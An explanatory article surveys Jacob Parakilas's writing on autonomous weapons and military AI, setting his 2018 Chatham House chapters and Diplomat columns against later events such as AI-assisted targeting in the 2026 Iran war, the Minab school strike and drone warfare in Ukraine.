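# Jacob Parakilas on autonomous weapons and military uses of artificial intelligence

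## Who is Jacob Parakilas, and what is the public record of their views?

Jacob Parakilas is a defence analyst at RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND. He has written about autonomous weapons and the role of artificial intelligence (AI) in military and political decisions. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while campaigners call them "killer robots". Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particular kinds of arms. A central dispute has been whether to ban them outright.

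Parakilas has published little on the subject. The main pieces are two chapters, written with a colleague, in *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* (Cummings, Roff and colleagues, 2018), a report from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House; a series of columns, written alone, for the online magazine The Diplomat in 2020 and 2021; and a RAND Europe report written with ten others.

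### Career

Parakilas's career began in 2007 with work on student visas for the US government, according to The Diplomat's author page, *Jacob Parakilas*. The work involved certifying American schools and universities so that their foreign students could obtain visas, according to *Jacob Parakilas* (2025), a speaker profile from the Estonian defence institute ICDS. Parakilas also worked at two Washington organisations: the Arms Control Association, which promotes arms-control agreements, and the World Security Institute, a research organisation. The only source for those two jobs is the author note in the 2018 report, which gives neither dates nor job titles.

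The same note lists three subjects of academic research: nuclear weapons, violent non-state groups in the Middle East, and drug violence and the arms trade in Mexico. Parakilas took a master's degree in Middle East and Central Asian security at St Andrews and a doctorate in international relations at the London School of Economics (LSE). The research on Mexico is the easiest to trace. The doctoral thesis, *The Mexican drug "war"* (2013), covers 2006 to 2012. In it, Parakilas argues that under certain conditions the drugs trade creates a "market of violence", in which people with no political aims have reason to commit kinds of violence that criminals normally avoid.

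A 2012 blog post, *Between War and Crime?*, sets out the idea for a general reader. Parakilas found fault with both of the usual descriptions of Mexico's conflict. He argued that calling it a war invites a military response, and the Mexican army had little training in counter-insurgency. Crime is a closer description, but criminals usually profit by avoiding or corrupting the state, and the cartels had been attacking it directly for half a decade. Parakilas also wrote that the cartels could buy assault weapons and heavy rifles with relative ease just across the US border, and that without American guns they would not be so "spectacularly well-armed".

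Parakilas was then head of weapons at Action on Armed Violence, a London organisation that works to reduce armed violence. Web searches turn up nothing published under Parakilas's name for the group, though a survey by Dodd and Perkins (2014), *Explosive Events*, thanks Parakilas and four others without saying what any of them contributed. Using English-language press reports, Dodd and Perkins counted 37,809 people killed or injured by explosive weapons in 2013, 82% of them civilians. Improvised bombs accounted for 73% of the civilian casualties and air-launched weapons for about 6%. Strikes by drones, planes and helicopters all went into the same category unless the press named the munition. The group's weapons work in those years dealt mostly with car bombs, mortars and artillery, so the job title is not evidence of a position on autonomous weapons.

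From 2014 to 2019 Parakilas was deputy head of the US and the Americas Programme at Chatham House. The post covered American politics and foreign policy and, according to The Diplomat's page, involved explaining US affairs to audiences outside the country. Parakilas also led the operational concept for the institute's Simulation Centre and coordinated seven policy wargames, exercises in which players take the parts of governments in a crisis, according to the ONE Conference profile *Jacob Parakilas*. Web searches turn up no Chatham House event on AI or weapons that Parakilas spoke at or chaired.

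Parakilas then moved to Lagos, worked as a consultant, and wrote The Diplomat's column on defence technology and future war. They next joined the political-military team at the US Embassy in London, which handled the defence relationship between the US and the UK. Parakilas now leads RAND Europe's work on defence strategy and policy, and has run research and wargames for the British, Ukrainian and allied governments. The International Risk Podcast's *Dr Jacob Parakilas* still lists the trade in drugs and arms among Parakilas's interests, along with the war in Ukraine and the evolution of military technology.

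So Parakilas moved from groups that want fewer weapons, or tighter rules for them, to an organisation that advises the governments that buy them. This is useful context for the later work, but an employer is poor evidence of a person's opinions.

### What the terms mean

Engineers and diplomats use the word "autonomous" differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who then ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, gives the engineers' definition in the 2018 report's chapter on war. Chatham House had already released the chapter as a paper, Cummings (2017), *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*. In her account, an automated system follows fixed if–then rules, so the same input always produces the same output unless something breaks. An autonomous system reasons by probability. It uses sensor data to build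 a model of the world around it and guesses at the best action, so it may behave differently when given the same input twice.

Some surroundings make the guessing harder than others. A drone that only has to navigate the sky can manage with a map of routes, obstacles and no-fly zones, a radar to correct the map, and coordinates for its destination. A driverless car has to track every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and estimate where each will be in a few seconds. Cummings concluded that autonomous systems work best where their model of the world is accurate and there is little uncertainty in the world itself, both of which are rare on battlefields.

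The diplomats' definition depends instead on whether a person acts between switching the weapon on and the attack. The two definitions can therefore classify the same weapon differently. For example, a gun might fire, by a fixed rule, at any object approaching above a certain speed. Cummings would class it as automated because nothing in it is probabilistic, but a negotiator in Geneva could class it as autonomous because no one approves the shot. The reverse also happens when an aircraft plans its own route by probabilistic reasoning but leaves every decision to fire to a human.

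A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person steers it and fires its weapons from a distance. Parakilas and Hannah Bryce, formerly assistant head of Chatham House's International Security Department, made this distinction in their introduction to the 2018 report. They wrote that autonomy is the central issue in the debate over robotic weapons and distinguishes that debate from the one over drones.

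"Meaningful human control" is the standard that people must keep real control over decisions to use force. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) recorded that the phrase became a major theme when governments met under the CCW in May 2014. A strict reading might require a person to approve each target, while a lenient one might only require that a commander understand the weapon, choose where and when to use it, and be able to call it off. In their 2018 conclusions, Bryce and Parakilas placed the phrase "at the heart of discussions" on controlling autonomous weapons, but did not say which reading they had in mind. The term still needed defining in 2025, when *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper with recommendations for the US Department of War, recommended that the department adopt a clear, operational definition.

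The difference between banning a weapon and regulating it matters for everything Parakilas wrote about arms control. A ban is a treaty that prohibits a whole class of weapon, as the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty does for anti-personnel mines. Regulation leaves the weapon lawful but can limit how many a state may hold, where it may use them and to whom it may sell them, or set out how others can check that it complies. The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 2 April 2013, is an example. The Geneva research group Small Arms Survey described it as an instrument to regulate the transfer of conventional arms. A rule can also restrict only where a weapon is used. Dodd and Perkins quoted the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, urging all sides in a conflict to avoid explosive weapons with wide-area effects in populated places, which would leave the same shells lawful in open country.

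A treaty's effect depends largely on how broadly it defines the weapons it bans. For instance, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would leave those that target incoming missiles either regulated or not covered by any rule.

### The 2014 conference

Chatham House had taken up the subject before the 2018 report. It held its first conference on autonomous military technologies on 24 and 25 February 2014 in London, a few months before the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported in *Chatham House conference* that about 150 people attended, from governments, armed forces, industry, think tanks, universities, civil society and the press. The sponsor was BAE Systems, the arms manufacturer that built the Taranis, an experimental uncrewed aircraft that the Campaign regarded as the leading British forerunner of an autonomous weapon.

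The Campaign, a coalition of organisations that wants a ban, was nevertheless well represented. Its speakers included the roboticist Noel Sharkey, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, and Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the effort to ban landmines. Other campaigners came from Amnesty International, Article 36, PAX, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and Action on Armed Violence. Parakilas worked at Action on Armed Violence before joining the host, Chatham House, some time in 2014, but no available account shows that Parakilas attended.

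Cummings was probably at the conference. An undated notice from Future Intelligence, the media partner, lists her as keynote speaker at a two-day Chatham House conference on killer robots that appears to be the same event.

The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so the public record comes from a handful of people with positions of their own. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force who spoke on a panel, wrote in *Autonomous Weapons at Chatham House* (2014) that a ban had moved from a fringe idea to the CCW's agenda within a year, and that the conference had revealed a lot of common ground. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, praised the mix of people in *Reflections on the Chatham House Autonomy Conference* (2014).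 He limited his comments to lethal weapons because he thought the discussion had focused on them.

The Campaign disputed Scharre's account. It said the conference had covered every type of autonomous weapon, including non-lethal ones, and that participants had agreed less often than he suggested. It acknowledged that there appeared to be universal agreement that humans should stay in control of lethal force, but said several speakers then qualified this by suggesting that a system with no meaningful human control might be both lawful and useful. The Campaign also complained that lawyers sympathetic to autonomous weapons had dominated the panel on international law. Its representatives had an interest in presenting the question as open, while Scharre's list of takeaways favoured consensus. Even so, the qualifications meant that people in February 2014 could endorse the same principle of human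 control and draw opposite conclusions about a treaty. The principle was still unsettled when Bryce and Parakilas wrote about it four years later.

### Who wrote what

Chatham House's International Security Department produced the 2018 report jointly with the programme where Parakilas was deputy head. It considers the effects of AI on war, human security and the economy over the following 10 to 15 years. Parakilas and Bryce wrote the six-page introduction, which sorts the uses of AI in politics into three roles, and the four pages of conclusions and recommendations, which include a passage on a possible ban. The three chapters in between, which make up most of the report, are by Cummings on warfare; Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of military technology, on human security; and Kenneth Cukier of The Economist on the economy.

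This matters because Parakilas and Bryce often repeat other contributors' arguments in their joint chapters. In the introduction, they suggest that autonomous weapons may be further from wide acceptance than people think, and credit the judgement to Cummings. In the conclusions, they also credit her with the point that much of the underlying technology comes from private companies. They endorsed these claims enough to build on them, but the evidence is in Cummings's chapter, as is the distinction between automated and autonomous systems. There is also no way to tell which co-author wrote a given sentence, even from the subject matter, because Bryce had worked on explosive weapons and human security.

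The report's recommendations appear in the executive summary, which has no byline, and more fully in the chapter that Bryce and Parakilas signed. Chatham House then published a shortened version on its website as *Artificial Intelligence in International Affairs* (2018), under the names of Cummings and Roff. A reader who found the call for clear codes of practice there would credit it to Cummings and Roff, who did not sign the chapter it came from. According to the report, Chatham House has no opinions of its own and responsibility lies with the authors.

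The Diplomat lists twelve columns under Parakilas's sole byline between 29 October 2020 and 13 January 2021, roughly one a week, on one page of a five-page archive. AI and robotics were one of several recurring interests. "Swarms of Glory" discussed large groups of cooperating robots, and "Militaries Are Planning for an Autonomous Revolution" questioned whether the technology would be ready. Other columns covered the infantry rifle, weapons in space, Europe's military reach in Asia and the storming of the US Capitol. The columns were short and, unlike the 2018 report, were not peer reviewed, but they are the best evidence of Parakilas's own views because no co-author had to agree to them.

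## What part should AI play in military and political decisions?

Parakilas wrote, with Bryce in 2018 and alone in 2020, that AI would inform decisions and people would go on making them. In their introduction to the report by Cummings and colleagues, Parakilas and Bryce reasoned that politics, which involves weighing competing aims, might be one of the hardest human activities to automate, especially between states. They expected AI to change what leaders know and how quickly they have to act, but thought it safe to assume that people would keep making the top decisions. This was mainly a forecast. They gave their main reason for wanting a person in charge, accountability, only in the conclusions.

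### Three roles for AI

Parakilas and Bryce divided the political uses of AI into analytical, predictive and operational roles. In an analytical role, software looks for patterns in large amounts of data. For example, it could monitor the sensors that a treaty on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons may depend on. This work needs a trained specialist but is tedious, and tedium would not affect the software's performance. The software might raise many false alarms at first, but its accuracy would quickly improve as specialists corrected it.

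A government preparing for a negotiation might use machine learning to predict the other side's positions and tactics. Parakilas and Bryce were more doubtful about this use. Predictive software did not necessarily beat human forecasters, and they thought there was unlikely to be a single clear standard of success. Negotiators also face opponents who are trying to outdo them and may have their own predictive software. The report's unsigned executive summary adds that accurate and trusted prediction could create a gap in power between states that have it and states that do not.

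Operational roles cover machines that act in the physical world, such as driverless trucks, crewless ships and autonomous weapons. Parakilas and Bryce expected the effects to be mostly indirect for some time, starting with lost jobs and the political disruption that follows. They doubted that autonomous weapons alone would change the balance of power.

This scheme usefully separates software that advises from machines that act, but it is a poor guide to danger. The executive summary predicted that analytical uses would have "attenuated rather than transformative" effects and that the radical changes would come from operational uses. But software that sorts intelligence counts as analytical even when it produces a list of places to bomb.

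### Centaurs and the interface problem

Parakilas and Bryce expected governments to adopt AI gradually. A government that trusts its analysts has little reason to hand their work to an unproven system, so AI would have to match people's results at a similar cost, and it would work alongside the analysts. Such a team is called a "centaur", after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. The machine processes the data, while the person spot-checks it, corrects it and decides what the results mean for policy. The US military had already tried such teams by 2018. Parakilas and Bryce called centaurs the best chance for a measured move away from sole human oversight, which suggests they did not expect the arrangement to be permanent.

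The case for centaurs is that machines and people make different mistakes, so each can catch the other's. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S in self-driving mode drove at full speed into the side of a truck, killing the car's driver. Sunlight was reflecting off the truck's white trailer, and the car's sensors could not distinguish the trailer from the sky. Parakilas and Bryce found it hard to imagine a human driver making that mistake. But software does not drive drunk, tired or distracted, as people often do.

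In the same crash, the car neither braked nor warned the driver, but investigators held the driver ultimately responsible for failing to supervise it. To supervise it properly, the driver would have had to watch the road as closely as if driving, with almost nothing to do. Parakilas and Bryce concluded that teaming people with machines creates new opportunities for error, and that responsibility can "slip through the cracks" unless designers take extreme care in building and testing the interface, meaning whatever carries information between the machine and the person, such as a screen or an alarm. They applied the warning to people higher up the chain of command as well as to individual operators.

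In the conclusions, Bryce and Parakilas argued that centaurs could improve decisions while leaving ultimate responsibility with a person, which matters because accountability is a key principle of liberal democracy. They saw opaque software as an obstacle because policymakers mostly cannot follow how an AI system reached its output (the "black box" problem). Blame is also harder to assign when the harm is delayed or indirect. They proposed no rule for assigning blame and warned that efforts to ensure liability could stifle innovation. This is a problem for centaurs, because an officer who cannot tell why software proposed a target is responsible for the decision but poorly placed to judge it.

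### The October 2020 column on prediction

Parakilas returned to prediction in October 2020 with *Imagination, Probability, and War*, a column he wrote alone for The Diplomat. It begins with the 1950s, when American and Soviet theorists assumed that future wars would be nuclear. One or both sides tested or deployed nuclear torpedoes, artillery shells, landmines and a nuclear bazooka that endangered its own crew. The expected nuclear battles never happened. The weapons were expensive, their fallout was unpredictable and using them risked escalation, and precision-guided weapons eventually did the same jobs. Parakilas thought militaries were now investing in AI to help them foresee the future of war. He saw little point in trying to slow this down, partly because multilateral control would be so difficult.

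Parakilas accepted that better data and models had improved forecasts of weather, population growth and elections, but he distinguished modelling from prediction. Having more data is different from having full command of it. A model built in 1955 from the newest weapons would have included plenty of nuclear artillery and very little precision guidance.

The column assumes the same division of labour as the 2018 introduction, with machines sorting the data and humans making the decisions. Parakilas again thought the interface between the two was the hard part. Software is good at finding patterns, while people can think laterally but have biases and cannot process nearly as much data. A neural network might produce something like creativity, but decision-makers might not recognise it, or it might be irrelevant to any plausible future. Parakilas warned that if machines cannot make up for the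 limits of human thinking, militaries are creating "new, exploitable blind spots". The column does not explain how an enemy would exploit them, but one plausible way is to learn which patterns the software looks for and then hide or fake them.

Parakilas's last argument is that people's idea of war depends on knowing they can die in it, whereas computers have no frame of reference for fear, either for themselves or for humanity, and run their code until they stop.

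The nuclear analogy is a good warning against planning around one technology, but it gives no reason to think that people imagine future wars better than machines would, since the forecasters who got it wrong were human. The argument about fear is also incomplete. Fear might restrain a leader in a nuclear crisis, but people under threat also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor (2026) recalls in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that there was no AI to speak of, and that investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel within range of enemy aircraft.

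### Maven and the Minab school strike

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, applied this division of labour on a very large scale. The US used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support platform built on Palantir software. It sorts information and proposes targets, but formally leaves the decision to a person. With its help, according to O'Connor, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

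On the first day, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the US and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children; other counts range from 156 to at least 168. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*.

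The causes of the strike are in dispute. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, so most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officials. In March, officials said that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common kind of human error, according to a New York Times article that appeared in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

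In later accounts, AI played a larger part. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard site and that Maven then recommended it as a target. They also said that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, which it linked partly to staff cuts. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the targeting platform had carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency".

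Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also lists old intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting as contributing causes. It includes Palantir's response that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack, and retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision.

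These accounts are largely compatible. Leaving an old label in a database is a human failure, and software that turns the label into a recommendation within minutes spreads the failure faster. They still differ on how much difference trust in Maven made, which is hard to settle without the Pentagon's findings.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, Minab also exposes a gap in the argument for centaurs. Parakilas and Bryce relied on machines and people making different mistakes, but here Maven appears to have repeated a mistake already in the military's records. The Tesla's driver could have looked up and seen the truck, but an officer who checks a recommendation against the outdated record it was based on will only see that the two match. The check is worth much more when the person has independent evidence, such as a recent photograph or advice from someone whose job is to look for civilians.

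CNN's account also complicates the argument about interfaces. If the platform did display the right warnings, a better interface would not have saved the school unless commanders had also given their staff time and orders to act on those warnings.

### Is it enough that a human formally decides?

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, which makes meaningful human control harder to ensure. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That figure indicates the overall pace, not the time spent on each target, because many teams can work in parallel and planners can prepare targets in advance.

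The human side of targeting may have been weak before Maven arrived. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do the work.

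These are experts' judgements, which do not measure how often officers accept bad recommendations or show that AI has made mistakes more common per strike. Even if AI left the error rate unchanged, more strikes would mean more mistakes. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this type of error if it simply copied existing military tasks. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because the military then cannot tell whether its tools are helping.

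A second case from 2026 involved no strike. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that a report circulated across the US military that spring had falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Walker (2026) in *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China*, an analyst at a special operations command had relied on AI for the claim, and the military deployed planes and prepared to board the ship before discovering the error. The claim that this "almost started a war" comes from one anonymous source, so the danger may be exaggerated. The analyst wrote the report and other people acted on it, and having a human author may have made the AI's mistake look more credible.

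The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar worry about nuclear weapons. It warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information behind nuclear decisions, and recommends that governments examine the conventional sensors and intelligence that inform those decisions as well as the command systems.

For a human decision to be more than a formality, the person making it therefore needs time, independent information and the freedom to say no, and someone has to check the results. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), US Central Command has tightened its procedures since Minab and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help if the software uses newer images, but would do little if it relies on the same outdated records.

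Accountability has also proved difficult, and the main reason seems to be that the Pentagon has not released its findings, rather than that the software is opaque. An ordinary investigation can trace an outdated label, an ignored warning or an absent specialist. Congressman Jason Crow asked on 13 October for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. Keeping a human in charge gives investigators someone to question, but the public needs to see the findings before it can hold anyone responsible.

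The 2020 column's doubts about data and imagination also apply to the wider war. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. Feldstein said leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Maven could find more targets, but people still had to decide what the strikes were meant to achieve.

### The forecast about general AI

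Parakilas and Bryce thought artificial general intelligence, which might do any cognitive or operational task that now needs human intelligence, would probably take "decades, or perhaps centuries" to develop. As an example of machines' limits, they wrote that a computer could sort thousands of cat pictures and still fail to recognise a cat whose face was temporarily hidden. They therefore advised policymakers to concentrate on nearer-term uses.

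The 2018 executive summary described AI as "somewhat mundane" and very likely to remain so for the foreseeable future. It also said general AI would require advances in understanding what cognition is, but much of the progress since then has come without a settled theory of cognition. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Claude, a general-purpose language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, although it did not directly create targets.

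The forecast has not strictly failed, because only eight years have passed and the definition covers operational tasks as well as intellectual ones. The report's horizon of 10 to 15 years ends between 2028 and 2033. But "centuries" is now very hard to defend, and even "decades" looks too slow. The advice to concentrate on nearer-term uses has held up better, because nothing that reportedly went wrong at Minab required general AI. Parakilas and Bryce also argued that even if progress were faster, people would still resist handing responsibility to machines. So far the US military has kept people formally in charge of its strikes, while relying on software for much more of the work before them.

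## Would autonomous weapons change war?

In their 2018 introduction to the report by Cummings and colleagues, Parakilas and Bryce doubted that autonomous weapons alone would change the balance of power. They wrote that an autonomous strike aircraft can stay in the air longer than a piloted one and is more expendable, but is less flexible and versatile, so it is not inherently more powerful. They expected a bigger change in how policymakers see and respond to threats.

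Parakilas and Bryce allowed several exceptions. Machines react faster than people, which might matter in space, in cyberspace or against hypersonic weapons (those that travel at more than five times the speed of sound). Cyberweapons that learn could become far more effective. Swarms, large groups of cheap robots that coordinate with little human direction, might create entirely new military capabilities, but they thought it premature to call swarms ready for use.

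Their main example compares one aircraft with another. It leaves out what happens when an expendable weapon is cheap enough for an army to use thousands a day, which turned out to matter a great deal in Ukraine.

### Why Cummings thought full autonomy was distant

Cummings made the technical argument. She ranked tasks in four levels of increasing uncertainty: skills, rules, knowledge and expertise. Skills are quick, practised responses, such as adjusting an aircraft's controls in response to its gauges. Computers do this well if their sensors are good. Rules are stored procedures. When a fire light comes on, for example, a pilot steadies the aircraft and then looks up what to do. Software can often follow the same steps.

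People need knowledge when no procedure fits. In 2009, both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 failed after take-off from New York. The captain had to picture how each option would turn out and chose to land on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. Cummings wrote that no autopilot could have responded that way. Expertise adds the judgement and intuition to make such decisions quickly. Her example of expertise was deciding to release a weapon.

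How hard an attack is depends on the target. Many countries already had missiles that could hit a fixed point on a military base. A drone sent to kill one person would have to recognise that person from live images and be sure it would not harm bystanders, which Cummings said no drone could do. She called the software "brittle" because it can fail in situations only slightly different from its training. One well-known program identified objects correctly only 15.8% of the time when choosing among some 22,000 categories.

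Cummings also blamed military culture. The US Air Force was considering building more F-22 fighters instead of buying more drones. A Predator drone could do most of the same jobs as an F-22 apart from air combat, and it cost $3,679 an hour to fly, compared with $68,362 for the F-22. The best engineers were leaving for technology and car companies, so she feared that the autonomous weapons that did arrive would lack proper safeguards and testing.

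Her figures on image recognition are long out of date, but small drones still face a similar problem. Steckler (2026), a former US Army aviation officer, reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that the best object-detection models that run on small devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Reasoning models on a drone take far longer to decide than a battle allows. Much of the difficulty now is fitting capable AI into something light and cheap.

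### The Kargu-2 in Libya

An autonomous weapon may have attacked people in Libya as early as March 2020. Government forces were driving back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, and the government side's Turkish weapons included the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives into its target. UN experts reported a year later that such weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without a data link to an operator. In *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová cites both that passage and an article from The Verge that explains why it is not proof of an autonomous attack.

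A person can also fly the Kargu-2 manually, and the UN experts did not establish which mode the forces used or say outright that a drone acting alone had killed anyone. The fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to know what caused each casualty. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the UN text "heavily implies" autonomous use, while Jack McDonald of King's College London thought it possible but unproven. Kallenborn pointed out that the drone looks the same in either mode, so witnesses could not tell which one was used.

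The experts called Turkey's technology decisive in western Libya, but that technology also included remotely piloted drones, jamming and better intelligence, so how much autonomy contributed is unknown. The Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1980s, is better evidence for Parakilas and Bryce's view. It can circle for up to nine hours and dives onto any air-defence radar it detects. It meets the diplomats' definition of an autonomous weapon, and it has existed for decades without overturning the balance of power. However, the Harpy only has to recognise a radar signal, which is much easier than telling a soldier from a civilian.

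### "Swarms of Glory"

Parakilas gave swarms more weight in *Swarms of Glory*, an article he wrote alone for The Diplomat in November 2020. In the early 2000s, American strategists had worried that Iran would overwhelm the US Navy's few expensive ships with a swarm of speedboats and missiles. By 2020, a swarm usually meant a mass of simple robots. The robots would have to navigate without colliding, share data, adapt to events and resist jamming, while staying cheap and durable enough to compete with ordinary weapons. Parakilas was not surprised that no military had yet used such a swarm in operations, but he thought China and the US were quickly overcoming the obstacles.

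Parakilas called swarms a "leapfrog capability" because a poor country could gain precise striking power without first building a modern air force, as some had already done with larger drones. Armed groups might do the same, since insurgents were already using commercial drones for scouting, propaganda and attacks. Parakilas thought this appeal to rich and poor alike would make a ban very hard to achieve.

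The column's most original argument concerns peacetime. Most weapons are rarely used in combat. The only serving US Navy warship that had sunk an enemy vessel was the 200-year-old frigate USS Constitution, and China had not fought a war since 1979. But a state can send a warship to a disputed boundary to show its intent, and rivals know roughly what the ship can do. They may not know how to interpret a thousand armed quadcopters flying over a parade. Parakilas worried that states would not take swarms seriously until someone had used one to kill people.

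Weapons also support national myths about brave soldiers and clever commanders. Parakilas doubted that controlling a swarm would involve much heroism, and asked whether the myths could expand to include the programmers who refined its targeting software. To the side under attack, the deaths might look like mere slaughter, "an autonomous Verdun". Parakilas expected law, morality and strategy to adapt eventually, but did not know how much damage would be done first.

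### Cheap drones in Ukraine and beyond

Cheap drones did spread, but humans pilot most of them. By May 2025 they had caused more casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon, according to Clapp's *Military drone systems in the EU and global context* (2025). Steckler reports that Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 a day. Most are "first-person-view" drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Drone swarming is still immature and needs at least one pilot. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes AI guidance modules, called the state of swarming "overstated".

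Limited autonomy has made these drones much more effective. A pilot picks the target, and software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the link. The Fourth Law's module costs $300 per drone. Steckler cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The strikes remain imprecise. A person still selects the target, so these are not autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as still an aspiration.

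Parakilas and Bryce's 2018 argument is therefore half right. Autonomy did not transform the war by itself, but expendability mattered far more than they implied. Davis (2025) argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that cheap drones have transformed the character of war through their numbers. Comparing one drone with one piloted aircraft leaves out the effect of those numbers.

Ukraine also made the kind of leap that Parakilas had described. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, it attacked bombers at bases deep inside Russia. American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web Upended Traditional Rules of War* (2025) describes 117 remote-controlled drones that Ukraine had smuggled into Russia over 18 months. Ukrainian sources reported that the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*.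 Despite that title, the drones were not a swarm in Parakilas's sense, because people flew them.

The raid suggests that national myths can accommodate more than Parakilas feared. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) predicted that the raid would enter the history books as one of the war's best-executed covert operations. But the admiration was for its planning and daring, and a fully autonomous attack might involve less of both.

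Russia has been using drones outside open war to test Europe's defences, according to *In Russia’s Long Drone Shadow* (Zvenyhorodskyi, 2026). Cheap drones may therefore give states new ways to send signals as well as disrupting old ones. These signals are harder to interpret than a warship's visit because a stray drone can look like a deliberate probe.

The prediction about poor states and armed groups has held up well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* describes an age in which minor powers and non-state groups, as well as great powers, can field large numbers of cheap precision weapons. Rich countries have also copied poorer ones. The American LUCAS attack drone is a reverse-engineered version of Iran's Shahed. But acquiring these weapons often depends on a large supplier. Chinese drones make up more than 80% of the global commercial market,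 and Steckler notes that Ukraine still needs Chinese parts.

### What if autonomy disappoints?

In January 2021, Parakilas considered the opposite possibility in The Diplomat's *Militaries Are Planning for an Autonomous Revolution*. Companies had spent billions of dollars on driverless cars, but setbacks had led some to reconsider. Parakilas thought military robots would face similar trouble. Some would do repetitive jobs, such as delivering supplies, in places as complex as city streets, and others would have to adapt to fast, unpredictable combat. They would also be no safer from hacking or sabotage than existing computers.

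The column was too pessimistic about driverless cars, which Waymo now runs as taxis. But the limits of the service support the comparison with war. Steckler notes that Waymo's cars keep to validated roads, struggle in some weather and rely on remote operators in the US and the Philippines for advice in difficult situations. Waymo's latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where the cars will operate, and no military has comparable data for a battlefield it has yet to enter.

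Soldiers also try to fool the machines. US Marines evaded an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. The comparison is weaker for aircraft, because the sky has far fewer obstacles than a street.

Parakilas also assumed that security officials had no reason to accept a higher failure rate than civilian regulators would. This has proved wrong for cheap weapons, where Ukraine has accepted failure rates that no regulator would allow for a taxi. It kept launching unassisted drones even though reportedly only 10–20% of them reached their targets. It also cut the time for testing and approving uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that troops did not care about the risk of failure: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

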